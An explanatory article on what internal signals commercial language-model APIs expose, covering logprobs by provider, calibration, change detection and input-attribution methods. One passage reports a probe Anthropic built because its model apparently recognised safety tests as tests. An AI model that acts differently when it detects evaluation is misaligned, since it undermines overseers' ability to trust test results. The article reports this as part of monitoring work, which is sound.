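# Interpretability signals in commercial AI APIs: what labs expose, what they could expose, and what customers could do with it

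## What a model computes and what an API sends back

A language-model API is a web service that lets a program send text to a model on another company's computers and receive text in return. The company that runs the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is the provider, and whoever pays for the calls is the customer. To produce each reply, the provider's servers compute a very large set of intermediate numbers and discard most of them once the reply is finished. An internal signal is any of these numbers, or anything derived from them, other than the reply text. Customers of commercial APIs rarely see these signals, but researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do, have spent about a decade finding uses for them, largely on models they could run themselves.

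### One call, step by step

Suppose a customer sends the question "Which city is the capital of Australia?" The provider's software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model looks up a list of numbers for each token and from then on works only with these lists. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, each list has 8,192 entries.

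The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 80 of them in that version. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, so that the list at the question mark can take up something from "capital" and "Australia". The other part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the list at each position on its own. Neither part replaces the list; each adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the step for layer $\ell$ as

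$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$. (They leave out a rescaling operation called layer normalisation.) Substituting each layer into the next gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right).$$

The list after layer 40 is therefore the token's original list plus everything that 40 attention parts and 40 MLPs have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer an activation. The residual stream is a convenient place to take a reading because whatever an early layer added is still in the sum unless a later layer has cancelled it.

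After the last layer, the model multiplies the list at the final position by one more matrix. This produces a raw score, or logit, for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens that could come next, and completes one forward pass. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and a sampler uses them to draw one token. Customers often have some control over the draw. OpenAI's API reference page *Cancel a response* lists a temperature setting between 0 and 2, with higher values making the output more random. The server appends the drawn token, which is "Canberra" if the model answers correctly, and runs the stack again for the next token, repeating until the model produces a stop marker. Then it turns the token numbers back into text. A reasoning model repeats this loop many more times because it writes out working text before the answer.

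### Where a provider could copy something out

Activations are the earliest values the server could save, and it holds them in memory as $h_\ell$ after each layer. A customer could not make sense of 8,192 unlabelled numbers by themselves, and several of the signals that researchers have proposed are ways of summarizing them.

A probe score is the output of a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained on a model's activations to detect one property, such as whether a name the model gives is invented. The score is a single number and can be computed for each token or for a whole answer.

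A feature activation comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item is called a feature and usually has a short label, such as "capital cities". The feature activation is that item's weight in the sum. Barez and colleagues define "feature" more strictly, as a structure that both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. They warn that many of the items SAEs extract may be non-causal or illusory, so a feature's label is a hypothesis about what its activation tracks.

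Written descriptions are the signal furthest removed from the raw numbers. A language model, sometimes one with extra training for this task, takes an activation as input and writes a sentence about what the activation seems to encode. Access to activations also allows steering, in which whoever runs a model changes its answer by adding to the activations or scaling them during the computation.

The end of the stack produces logits and logprobs. A logprob is the natural logarithm of the probability the softmax assigns to a token. If "Canberra" has a probability of 0.9, its logprob is about −0.105, while a token with a probability of 0.01 has a logprob of about −4.6.

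An attribution is a score for how much one part of the input contributed to a given output, such as the influence of the word "Australia" on the answer "Canberra". An ordinary forward pass doesn't compute these scores. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreto*, which describes an open-source software library, divide attribution methods into perturbation methods, which change the input and measure the effect on the output, and gradient methods, which take the derivative of the output with respect to the input. They say an attribution typically takes 10 to 100 forward passes or 5 to 20 gradient computations. A provider that offered attributions would have to run these in addition to generating the answer.

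Reasoning models add one more candidate, the reasoning summary. The provider writes this summary of the model's hidden working text and returns it in place of that text.

### From black box to white box

Writers on AI auditing classify access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box, terms that Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) took from security and software testing in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, a person can send inputs of their choice and study the outputs. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights (the learned parameters), activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it. They define grey-box access as anything in between, which may include access to token probabilities or inner activations. They also describe de facto white-box access, a form of grey-box access close to white-box, in which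 outsiders can run any analysis they like through an interface but cannot copy the parameters.

A customer can learn very little from the label "grey-box" alone. Casper and colleagues include inner activations in their definition of grey-box information, but their table of techniques rules out interpretability work on activations below the de facto white-box level, because its grey-box column treats token probabilities as the standard case. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, draw finer distinctions. They classify raw reasoning text as black-box, and logprobs, logits, read access to activations, safety classifier responses and fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. They define white-box access as starting when an evaluator can change activations as well as read them. Casper and colleagues' 2024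 table allows fine-tuning only above the grey-box level.

Outside the auditing literature, the meaning of "grey-box" varies even more. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) concerns investigations after something has gone wrong, where the typical grey-box investigator is a business that deploys someone else's model. Such a business has its own logs, prompts and records of tool calls, but no access to the model's internals. By that definition, an API customer who has never received any internal values already has grey-box access. Customers need to know which values they will receive, and the label "grey-box" does not specify them.

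An ordinary API reply gives customers black-box access. The example in Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* contains the answer text, the reason the model stopped, the number of tokens in and out, and a few identifiers. OpenAI's response object has 39 fields in the November 2026 reference, but most cover operational details such as status, processing tier, tool settings, cache diagnostics and token usage. Customers can also see part of the model's computation by requesting up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, each with its logprob. The reference has no field for activations, attributions, probe scores or features.

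Customers have to request even the logprobs, according to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, and the field for them is empty in OpenAI's sample reply. Customers can also request the reasoning tokens, but these arrive encrypted, so customers can pass them back to OpenAI in the next turn but can't read them. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) classifies access as grey-box rather than black-box if the model returns a probability. By that definition, a call to OpenAI with logprobs switched on gives limited grey-box access, while a plain call to either company gives only black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most third-party evaluations too.

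Some replies also include a safety check's decision. When a classifier monitoring the output stream intervenes, Anthropic ends the reply with the stop reason "refusal" and adds a category and an explanation, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes an error code for requests blocked by its monitoring, and alerts that customers can have sent to a web address. Customers can act on these decisions, but without a score they cannot set a different threshold or see how close an unblocked answer came to being blocked.

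### How much data each signal takes

Some of a model's internal data is too large for an API to send back. In a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer, at 2 bytes a number, one token produces 80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes of layer activations, or about 1.3 MB. An answer of 1,000 tokens produces 1.3 GB. These are the dimensions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, used here because providers of closed models mostly keep theirs private. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 126 layers of 16,384 numbers (*Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment*, 2026) and would produce about 4.1 MB per token.

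| Signal | Bytes per answer token | 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, all 80 layers | 1,310,720 | 1.3 GB |
| Logits for the whole vocabulary (128,000 × 2 bytes) | 256,000 | 256 MB |
| Activations, one layer | 16,384 | 16 MB |
| Attributions to a 1,000-token prompt (4 bytes each) | 4,000 | 4 MB |
| 100 active features (4-byte index, 2-byte strength) | 600 | 600 kB |
| 20 logprobs (4-byte token number, 4-byte value) | 160 | 160 kB |
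| One probe score | 4 | 4 kB |

The table's figure of a hundred active features is realistic for one layer. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found averages between about 38 and 118 active features per token in published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. Reading all 80 layers would increase the 600 bytes to 48,000. The table also assumes compact binary numbers. Most APIs reply in a text format that spells out every digit and field name, which makes each row several times larger but doesn't change the order of the rows.

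At 50 tokens a second, sending the full set of activations would take about 66 MB a second for each caller, or more than 500 megabits. The hundred features would take 30 kB a second and the probe score 200 bytes. The model also computes activations for the prompt, so a 10,000-token document would add 13 GB of raw data before the answer starts. A provider could therefore stream probe scores, logprobs or feature activations alongside the text using little bandwidth. It could also send one chosen layer to a customer who asked for it, but sending all layers for every token would amount to a bulk file transfer.

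People who train SAEs already face this storage problem. For an 8-billion-parameter model, *Llama Scope* (2024) estimates that text takes 2 bytes per token and activations take about 8,000, a 4,096-fold increase. It regenerated activations as needed instead of saving them in advance. *Gemma Scope* (2024) did save them. Activations for eight billion tokens took about 100 TiB for one reading point in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, and about 17 PiB for all reading points and layers of two models combined. It still estimated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was at least ten times cheaper than computing them again. A provider that wanted to let customers inspect past calls would also have to choose between storing and recomputing activations, with far larger models and far more traffic, and would probably keep only the small derived readings.

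Signals differ in how much computation they need as well as in how much data must be sent. An attribution is fairly small but may take dozens of forward passes to compute. A written description is only a sentence, but a model has to generate it. Activations need almost no extra computation, because the model already computes them to produce its answer, but they take a lot of data to send. A provider could avoid sending them by having the analysis run on its own servers. Under de facto white-box access, the customer's code would run there and only its results would leave. A provider that runs a fixed probe and returns the score offers a narrow version of this arrangement, with the analysis chosen in advance.

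### Existence, internal use and delivery

It is easy to confuse whether an internal signal exists for a given model, whether the provider uses it, and whether the customer receives it. Every call to a transformer produces activations, but a probe score requires a trained probe, and a feature activation requires an SAE trained on that particular model. A demonstration on Llama therefore does not prove that OpenAI or Anthropic has the equivalent for its own flagship model.

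A provider can document its own use of a signal without delivering that signal to customers. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes an example from the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. Anthropic suspected that the model was recognising its safety tests as tests, so its staff built a probe for that recognition and ran it during the tests. The probe gave a positive reading between 8 and 17% of the time. Anthropic's example API reply has no field for such a score. OpenAI does deliver logprobs, which customers can request and store. An API reference is good evidence only of what a provider delivers. A missing field does not show that the provider lacks the signal or that its staff are not monitoring it.

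## Token probabilities

Logprobs have come closer than any other internal signal to being an ordinary product feature, but several providers have offered them and then stopped. OpenAI's API reference lists them as an optional field, though the company's most capable model does not return them. Logprobs also measure something narrower than many customers assume.

### From logits to logprobs

From the logits $z_j$ of all the tokens in the vocabulary, the softmax function gives token $i$ a probability of

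$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Take a vocabulary of only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, and dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. For the logprobs, take the logarithm of both sides:

$$\ln p_i = z_i - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The logarithm of 11.107 is 2.41, so the three logprobs are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Each one is the token's logit minus the same constant, which means that the gaps between tokens are the same in both scales. A gap of 1 always means that one token is 2.72 times as likely as the other. (This close relation to the logits also helps outsiders recover some of a model's parameters from logprobs.)

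The temperature setting divides the logits by a number $T$ before the softmax. With $T = 2$, the same three tokens have probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and with $T = 0.5$ they have 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

The probability of a longer piece of text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its logprob is the sum of their logprobs. If the model writes "Canberra" as two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.99, the word has a probability of 0.891 and a logprob of −0.115. Every extra token lowers the total, so people who compare answers of different lengths usually divide the total logprob by the number of tokens.

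### What a top-k list leaves out

Customers get the logprobs of the sampled token and of the $k$ most likely tokens at that position, with $k$ usually capped at 20. No major API returns probabilities for the full vocabulary of 100,000 or more tokens. In the three-token example, a customer who asked for the top two would see 0.665 and 0.245, and could work out that 0.090 was left over but not which tokens it belonged to.

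Sometimes the sampler draws a token from outside the list of the 20 most likely. According to DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* reference, such a token gets a placeholder logprob of −9999.0. Read literally, this is a probability of zero, which is impossible for a token the model has just produced. A customer can conclude only that the probability was at most 1/21 (about 0.048), because 20 other tokens were at least as likely. The placeholder can also ruin an average. In a 100-token answer whose other tokens all have a logprob of −0.1, one placeholder lowers the mean from −0.1 to about −100.

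The listed probabilities are also for tokens, so they depend on wording as well as meaning. A model that would almost always name Canberra as Australia's capital may still divide its probability among answers that start with "Canberra", "The" and "It". A low logprob on the first token then reflects uncertainty about wording. Customers can avoid much of this problem by restricting the model's answer to a few fixed labels.

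### What each provider returns

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the developer guide to its current models, tells customers to remove the logprobs parameters unless they set reasoning effort to "none", which turns off the hidden working text. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship, and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so they can't return logprobs. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it. Terra reasons at medium effort by default, so its customers have to turn reasoning off to see any probabilities.

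The restriction predates GPT-6. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 accepted logprobs only with reasoning off, while the original GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions returned an error. A poster in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces the absence to o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. The error message, as a user quotes it in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, is "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", which doesn't explain why. Reasoning may not be the whole explanation. A user's tests in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* found that gpt-5-chat-latest also rejected logprobs, though another forum poster describes it as a non-reasoning model.

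Customers had trouble getting token probabilities even where OpenAI's guide allowed them. One user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* ran the same requests on four models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned server errors once the user requested two. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 and a server error from GPT-5.4 mini. These errors look like faults rather than policy, because the server returned a generic failure instead of the message for a forbidden request.

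Google's support for logprobs has been the most erratic. In the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user of Gemini 1.5 Flash reported hitting a daily limit on logprobs requests after three calls. Google then officially launched the feature in July 2025 on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses, with a choice of the top 1 to 20 alternatives. Logprobs show which words the model might have chosen and how likely each was, but not why, although *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), Google's announcement and tutorial, told developers that "the model's reasoning is no longer a black box". Around 24 October, users in the thread *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* found that Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning logprobs through the simpler Gemini API. None of them could find an announcement of the change, but one found that logprobs still worked on Vertex AI.

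Vertex AI customers lost logprobs next. A user reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had returned logprobs until, overnight, the server began responding that the model did not support them. Later, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug or a decision. The reply was that it was "WAI" (working as intended) and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". It gave no reason and did not suggest that they would return. J_Kvt could still get logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

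In another thread, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, LossFunctionary asked why Google's newer interface had no logprobs setting. Someone writing as "we" replied that Google had streamlined the interface by removing candidates, which are alternative complete answers to the same prompt, so that developers get the single best one. That doesn't explain why logprobs are missing, since a single answer also has a logprob for each of its tokens. Google Cloud's reference still listed both logprobs fields in March 2026, but models share the interface, so a listed field doesn't guarantee that a particular model fills it.

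Anthropic lets customers call its Claude models with software written for OpenAI's API, but its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists the logprobs request as "Ignored" and the matching response field as "Always empty". In September 2025, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* also listed the request as "Ignored". According to *Chat Completions*, xAI's reference for the Grok models, older models can return up to eight alternatives per token, but Grok 4.20 and newer models ignore the request. Neither company's page gives a reason.

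When an API silently ignores a request for logprobs, a customer who has switched from another provider gets an empty field and no error. If the customer's program replaces the missing value with zero, it will treat every answer as certain, because a logprob of 0 is a probability of 1.

DeepSeek is the exception. Its API reference, as of November 2026, documents up to 20 alternatives per token, with separate lists for the answer and for the reasoning text, which DeepSeek also returns. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* lists four settings that do not work while the model reasons, and logprobs are not among them.

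| Provider and models | Logprobs | Reason given for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | None |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | None |
| Google: Gemini 3.X | No, according to a forum reply | None beyond "working as intended" |
| Anthropic: Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No; the server ignores the request | None |
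| xAI: Grok 4.20 and newer | No; the server ignores the request | None |
| DeepSeek: deepseek-flash, deepseek-v4-pro | Yes, for answer and reasoning text | Not applicable |

### Why reasoning changes what a logprob measures

A reasoning model computes logits for each token just as any other model does, so nothing prevents its provider from sending logprobs, and DeepSeek's documentation provides for it. The difficulty lies in what the number means. Write $x$ for the question, $r$ for the working text and $y$ for the answer. The logprob on the answer gives $P(y \mid x, r)$, the probability of the answer after the working text that the model happened to write on this occasion. A customer who wants to know how sure the model is needs the probability averaged over all the working texts it might have written:

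$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, r)$$

Suppose a model's reasoning concludes that the capital is Canberra in 70% of runs and Sydney in 30%, and that the model copies its conclusion into the answer with a probability of 0.99 each time. The customer sees a logprob of about −0.01 in both cases, which suggests near certainty even though the answer varies between runs. This is because the logprob reflects how likely the answer is given the reasoning that precedes it. A confident but mistaken derivation therefore looks the same as a correct one, though the logprob can still carry some information when the reasoning ends undecided.

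DeepSeek's logprobs for the reasoning text only partly help. They would be low at the token where the reasoning turned towards Sydney, but also at hundreds of places where the model was choosing between two ways to phrase a sentence. Finding the token that mattered is a research problem, and the sum of the logprobs mostly measures length. At an average of −0.2 per token, 1,000 tokens of reasoning add up to −200 whether or not the conclusion is right.

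Turning reasoning off does not always avoid the problem. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning effort at "none", OpenAI advises customers to prompt the model to outline its steps before answering. The steps then appear in the visible reply, and the logprob of the final answer depends on them in the same way. To get a usable logprob, the customer has to ask for the answer first and lose any accuracy the steps would have added.

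Customers can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. If 70 of 100 replies say Canberra, the estimate of $P(y \mid x)$ is 0.70, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 100} \approx 0.046$, so the true value probably lies between 0.61 and 0.79. This method works on any model, even without logprobs, and averages over the hidden working as the formula requires. However, it requires 100 calls, each with its own reasoning tokens. The sampler also affects the result. Anthropic's newer models accept only a top-p setting of 0.99, which makes the sampler discard the least likely tokens beyond the first 99% of probability, so the rarest continuations never appear in the count.

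### Classification

The most natural use for logprobs is classifying text, where the whole answer may be one token. Dong gives the example of a model labeling a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant as positive, negative or neutral. In his illustrative output, "Neutral" has a logprob of −0.0214 (a probability of 0.979), "Positive" −4.8219 (0.008) and "Negative" −5.6293 (0.004).

He proposes two rules for using these numbers. A threshold rule accepts the label only if its probability exceeds a level such as 90%, which corresponds to a logprob above −0.105. A margin rule sends the case to a person if the gap between the top two logprobs is too small. The gap in the example is 4.80, so the model assigned "Neutral" about 120 times the probability of "Positive". With only a few labels the two rules mostly agree, because a top label above 0.9 is at least nine times as likely as the next one, which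 is a gap of at least 2.2. With many labels they can disagree. If the top label has 0.55 and nine others have 0.05 each, the gap is 2.4, so the case would pass a margin of 2.2 but fail the 90% threshold.

"Not eligible" and "Not applicable" may begin with the same token, so the first logprob cannot separate them and the customer has to add up the later ones. Dong's tutorial avoids formatting problems by restricting the model's output to the three permitted labels, a feature OpenAI calls structured outputs. OpenAI's customers could not always get logprobs with structured outputs. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who wanted logprobs as a lightweight confidence signal for labels sent GPT-5.1 the same greeting with structured outputs off and on. The reply contained nine logprobs with the feature off and none with it on. GPT-4.1, an older model, returned logprobs in both cases.

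### Confidence in retrieval answers

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software retrieves passages that seem relevant from the company's documents and a model answers from them. These companies would like to know when the passages don't support an answer. Dong suggests averaging the logprobs of the answer's tokens. In his notebook, he tests this on a fictional knowledge base with good retrieval, poor retrieval and no retrieval, and the average is highest with good retrieval. He calls this "a clear correlation", but three staged cases cannot establish one. He also doesn't report how often the score catches unsupported answers or how often it rejects good ones, and a customer would need to know both.

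Averaging logprobs can also hide uncertainty about a key fact, because most tokens in an answer are easy to predict whatever the facts are. Suppose 49 tokens in a 50-token answer have a logprob of −0.02, while the one that matters, a contract date, has a probability of only 0.1 and so a logprob of −2.30. The average is −0.066, compared with −0.020 if the model had been sure of the date. The lowest logprob, or the logprobs of the tokens in names and figures, would show the weak point far more clearly. None of these scores can detect when a model accurately copies from a passage that is wrong or out of date.

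Customers have nonetheless relied on token probabilities. The company that started the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* had used logprobs to measure confidence in its retrieval answers with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It had to remove the logprobs setting when it moved to GPT-5 mini, and it asked the forum for another way to score confidence.

Dong's remaining use is autocomplete, which offers the alternative tokens to the user as suggestions. His notebook feeds the model a sentence about living in Toronto one word at a time and shows the most likely next words at each step. These narrow from generic openings to "diversity" and "food". Autocomplete can work without accurate probabilities as long as the words are ranked sensibly.

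### Calibration

Thresholds do need accurate probabilities, or at least a known relation between the probabilities and the error rate. A model is calibrated if, among all the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.9, about 90% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts $N$ answers into groups by stated probability and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

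where group $b$ has $n_b$ answers. Suppose 100 answers have an average probability of 0.95 and 85 are right, and another 100 have an average of 0.70 and 65 are right. The error is then 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points.

Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, rewards calibration. The training loss is the negative logprob of whichever token actually came next. If a certain continuation occurs in a fraction $q$ of similar cases and the model gives it a probability of $p$, the average loss is

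$$-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. A model that has seen the continuation 60% of the time does best by giving it 0.6. What it becomes calibrated to is text, though. If people often write that Sydney is the capital, a well-calibrated predictor of their writing will reflect that.

Post-training, which turns this predictor into an assistant, can create a different incentive. Suppose the trainer gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the better of two possible answers is correct in 60% of cases. A model that gives the better answer with probability $p$ gets an average reward of $0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$. This is highest when $p = 1$, so training pushes the model to give that answer every time, and the logprob will then indicate certainty. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which limits this effect.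 How much calibration remains has to be measured for each model, so a customer shouldn't assume that answers with a probability of 0.98 are correct 98% of the time.

Customers can correct some of this if they have examples with known answers. They can divide the logprobs of the permitted labels by a constant $T$ and convert the results to probabilities that add up to 1, which is the same operation as raising the sampling temperature. With $T = 2$, the restaurant sentence's "Neutral" falls from 0.979 to 0.87. The customer chooses the $T$ that gives the known right answers the highest average logprob. The order of the labels stays the same, so the model makes the same mistakes, but the probabilities better match how often it is right. The method needs every label to appear in the top-k list, and $T$ holds only for the model and kind of question it was fitted on.

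### Detecting silent model changes

A provider can change the model behind an API without telling anyone, such as by swapping in new weights or storing the old ones at lower numerical precision to save money. Logprobs make these changes much easier to notice. A customer can send a fixed prompt at regular intervals, request one output token, and compare the logprobs with earlier results.

If an update moves the probability of one token from 0.60 to 0.57, someone who sees only text has to count how often the token appears. Detecting a difference this small 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, takes about 4,200 replies before the update and another 4,200 after it, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. With logprobs, the same change appears as a move from −0.511 to −0.562. Identical calls can return slightly different logprobs, but if that noise has a standard deviation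 of 0.02, a handful of calls before and after the update are enough.

Raising one token's logit by a small amount $d$ raises its logprob by about $(1-p)\,d$, where $p$ is the token's probability. If $d$ is 0.1, the logprob rises by about 0.04 for a token with a probability of 0.6 but by only 0.001 for one at 0.99. A monitor should therefore use prompts on which no token has a probability close to 1, and record the logprobs of the alternatives as well as that of the chosen token.

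Such a test can show that something in the system changed, but not what changed or whether the answers got worse. New weights, new hardware or an altered hidden instruction could produce the same shift. Some APIs also return a system fingerprint, a short code for the provider's configuration. xAI tells customers to monitor this code to detect changes in its backend. The provider generates the code, so it reflects only the changes the provider chooses to encode. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface leaves both the fingerprint and the logprobs empty, so its customers have to detect changes by counting replies.

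## Attributions to the input

A logprob shows how likely an answer was, but not which part of the prompt made it likely. A company whose software puts 50 passages from its files into every prompt may want to know which of them the model used. Attribution methods estimate this. Gradient methods require values from inside the model, but customers can run removal methods themselves by calling the model repeatedly with parts of the prompt missing.

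### Gradient methods

A gradient method starts with one number to explain, usually the logit of a token in the answer. Poché and colleagues use logits by default in their software library because the softmax makes each token's probability depend on every token's logit, so one token's probability can rise merely because another's logit fell. After the forward pass, the server works backwards through the layers to find how much the chosen logit $F$ would change if any one number in an input token's list changed slightly. This is backpropagation, the same calculation developers use in training.

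Gradient-times-input multiplies each of these slopes by the number it belongs to and adds up the results for each token:

$$a_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i},$$

where $e_i$ is the list of numbers for token $i$. If a token had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with slopes of 0.3 and 0.1, its score would be 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The score estimates how far the logit would fall if the token's numbers shrank to zero, assuming that the slope stayed the same all the way. That assumption often fails. Once the model has ample evidence for an answer, a little more or less of any one token makes almost no difference, so the slope is close to zero even for tokens that mattered a great deal.

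Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), addresses this by measuring the slope at many points. The server picks a baseline input $e'$, such as a prompt of blank tokens, and moves from it to the real input in small steps:

$$a_i = (e_i - e_i') \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(e' + \alpha(e - e')\bigr)}{\partial e_i}\, d\alpha.$$

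In practice, the integral is computed as an average over a limited number of steps, each with its own backward pass. The scores add up to $F(e) - F(e')$, the difference between the logit for the real prompt and the logit for the baseline. This property is called completeness. The scores depend on the baseline, so anyone who reads them needs to know which one the provider used.

Customers of a closed model can't run either method, because the API returns no gradients. Providers can, but they need a lot of extra memory, since backpropagation uses activations that the server would otherwise discard. *AtMan* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested a gradient method on one 80-gigabyte GPU. The method used more than twice the memory of an ordinary forward pass and ran out of memory on larger models and longer prompts.

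### Removal methods

The simplest removal method is leave-one-out. The customer records the logprob of the answer given the full prompt, then records the logprob of the same answer once for each passage, with only that passage deleted. A passage's score is how much the logprob drops when it is deleted. For 50 passages this takes 51 calls.

Leave-one-out considers each passage only in the company of all the others. Shapley values, which come from a 1953 result in game theory on how to divide the winnings of a team, average over every possible company. If $v(S)$ is the model's output when the prompt contains only the passages in set $S$, passage $i$ of $n$ gets

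$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

This is the average change from adding passage $i$ when the passages are added in random order. An exact calculation for 50 passages would take $2^{50}$ calls, or about $10^{15}$. The usual estimate averages over a sample of random orders. Each order takes 49 new calls, since all orders share the empty and full prompts, so 100 orders take about 4,900.

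Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, found a way to use far fewer calls. Their method deletes a random half of the sources (sentences, in most of their tests) and records the probability $f$ that the model gives to its original answer. After repeating this with different random deletions, it fits a linear formula,

$$\ln\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

in which $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ was present and 0 if it was missing. The weight $w_i$ is the source's attribution. The fitting procedure, LASSO, pushes most weights to exactly zero, which suits the problem because an answer usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for an article of 98 sentences. The researchers tried 32, 64, 128 and 256 deletions, and more of them could improve the scores further.

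| Method | Calls for 50 passages |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 51 |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256, plus the original call |
| Shapley values, 100 random orders | About 4,900 |
| Shapley values, exact | About $10^{15}$ |

On average, leave-one-out also uses prompts twice as long as ContextCite's. At 200 tokens per passage, it sends about 500,000 input tokens in total, while ContextCite's 32 prompts total 160,000.

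All these figures assume the customer can get the probability of a particular answer under a changed prompt. A top-k list of logprobs is enough if the answer is one label from a short list. For a longer answer, the customer needs an interface that scores text they supply. The German company Aleph Alpha has one, the /evaluate endpoint, which the company's *The PhariaInference API* describes as much faster than generating a completion.

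Without logprobs, customers have to send each version of the prompt many times and count the answers. At 100 replies per version, leave-one-out takes 5,100 calls, and the results are still rough. If the answer appears about 70% of the time, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so customers could easily miss a passage whose deletion lowers the frequency from 70% to 60%.

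Reasoning models raise a further problem. ContextCite can score a single statement in a reply, but it holds the earlier part of the reply fixed. If the model has already copied a date from the contract into its reply, deleting the contract may hardly affect a later sentence that repeats the date. Similarly, a provider that kept the hidden working text fixed might find that the passages contributed little to the final answer, because the model had already copied what it needed into that text. A customer who repeats the call gets new working text each time and so measures the effect of the passages on the whole process.

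### Two passages with the same fact

Suppose a customer asks how much notice a contract requires. Passage A, from the contract, and passage B, from a covering email, both give the notice period as 90 days. The other 48 passages are irrelevant. The model answers "90 days" if its input includes A, B or both, and never otherwise. If $v$ is 1 when the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise, then $v(\emptyset) = 0$ and $v(A) = v(B) = v(AB) = 1$.

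Deleting A changes nothing, because B is still there, and deleting B changes nothing either. Leave-one-out gives both passages a score of 0, the same as the 48 irrelevant ones. For the Shapley value, A comes before B in half of all orders and raises the output from 0 to 1. In the other half it comes second and adds nothing. Its score is therefore

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\,[v(A) - v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac12\,[v(AB) - v(B)] = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = \tfrac12,$$

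and B gets the other half.

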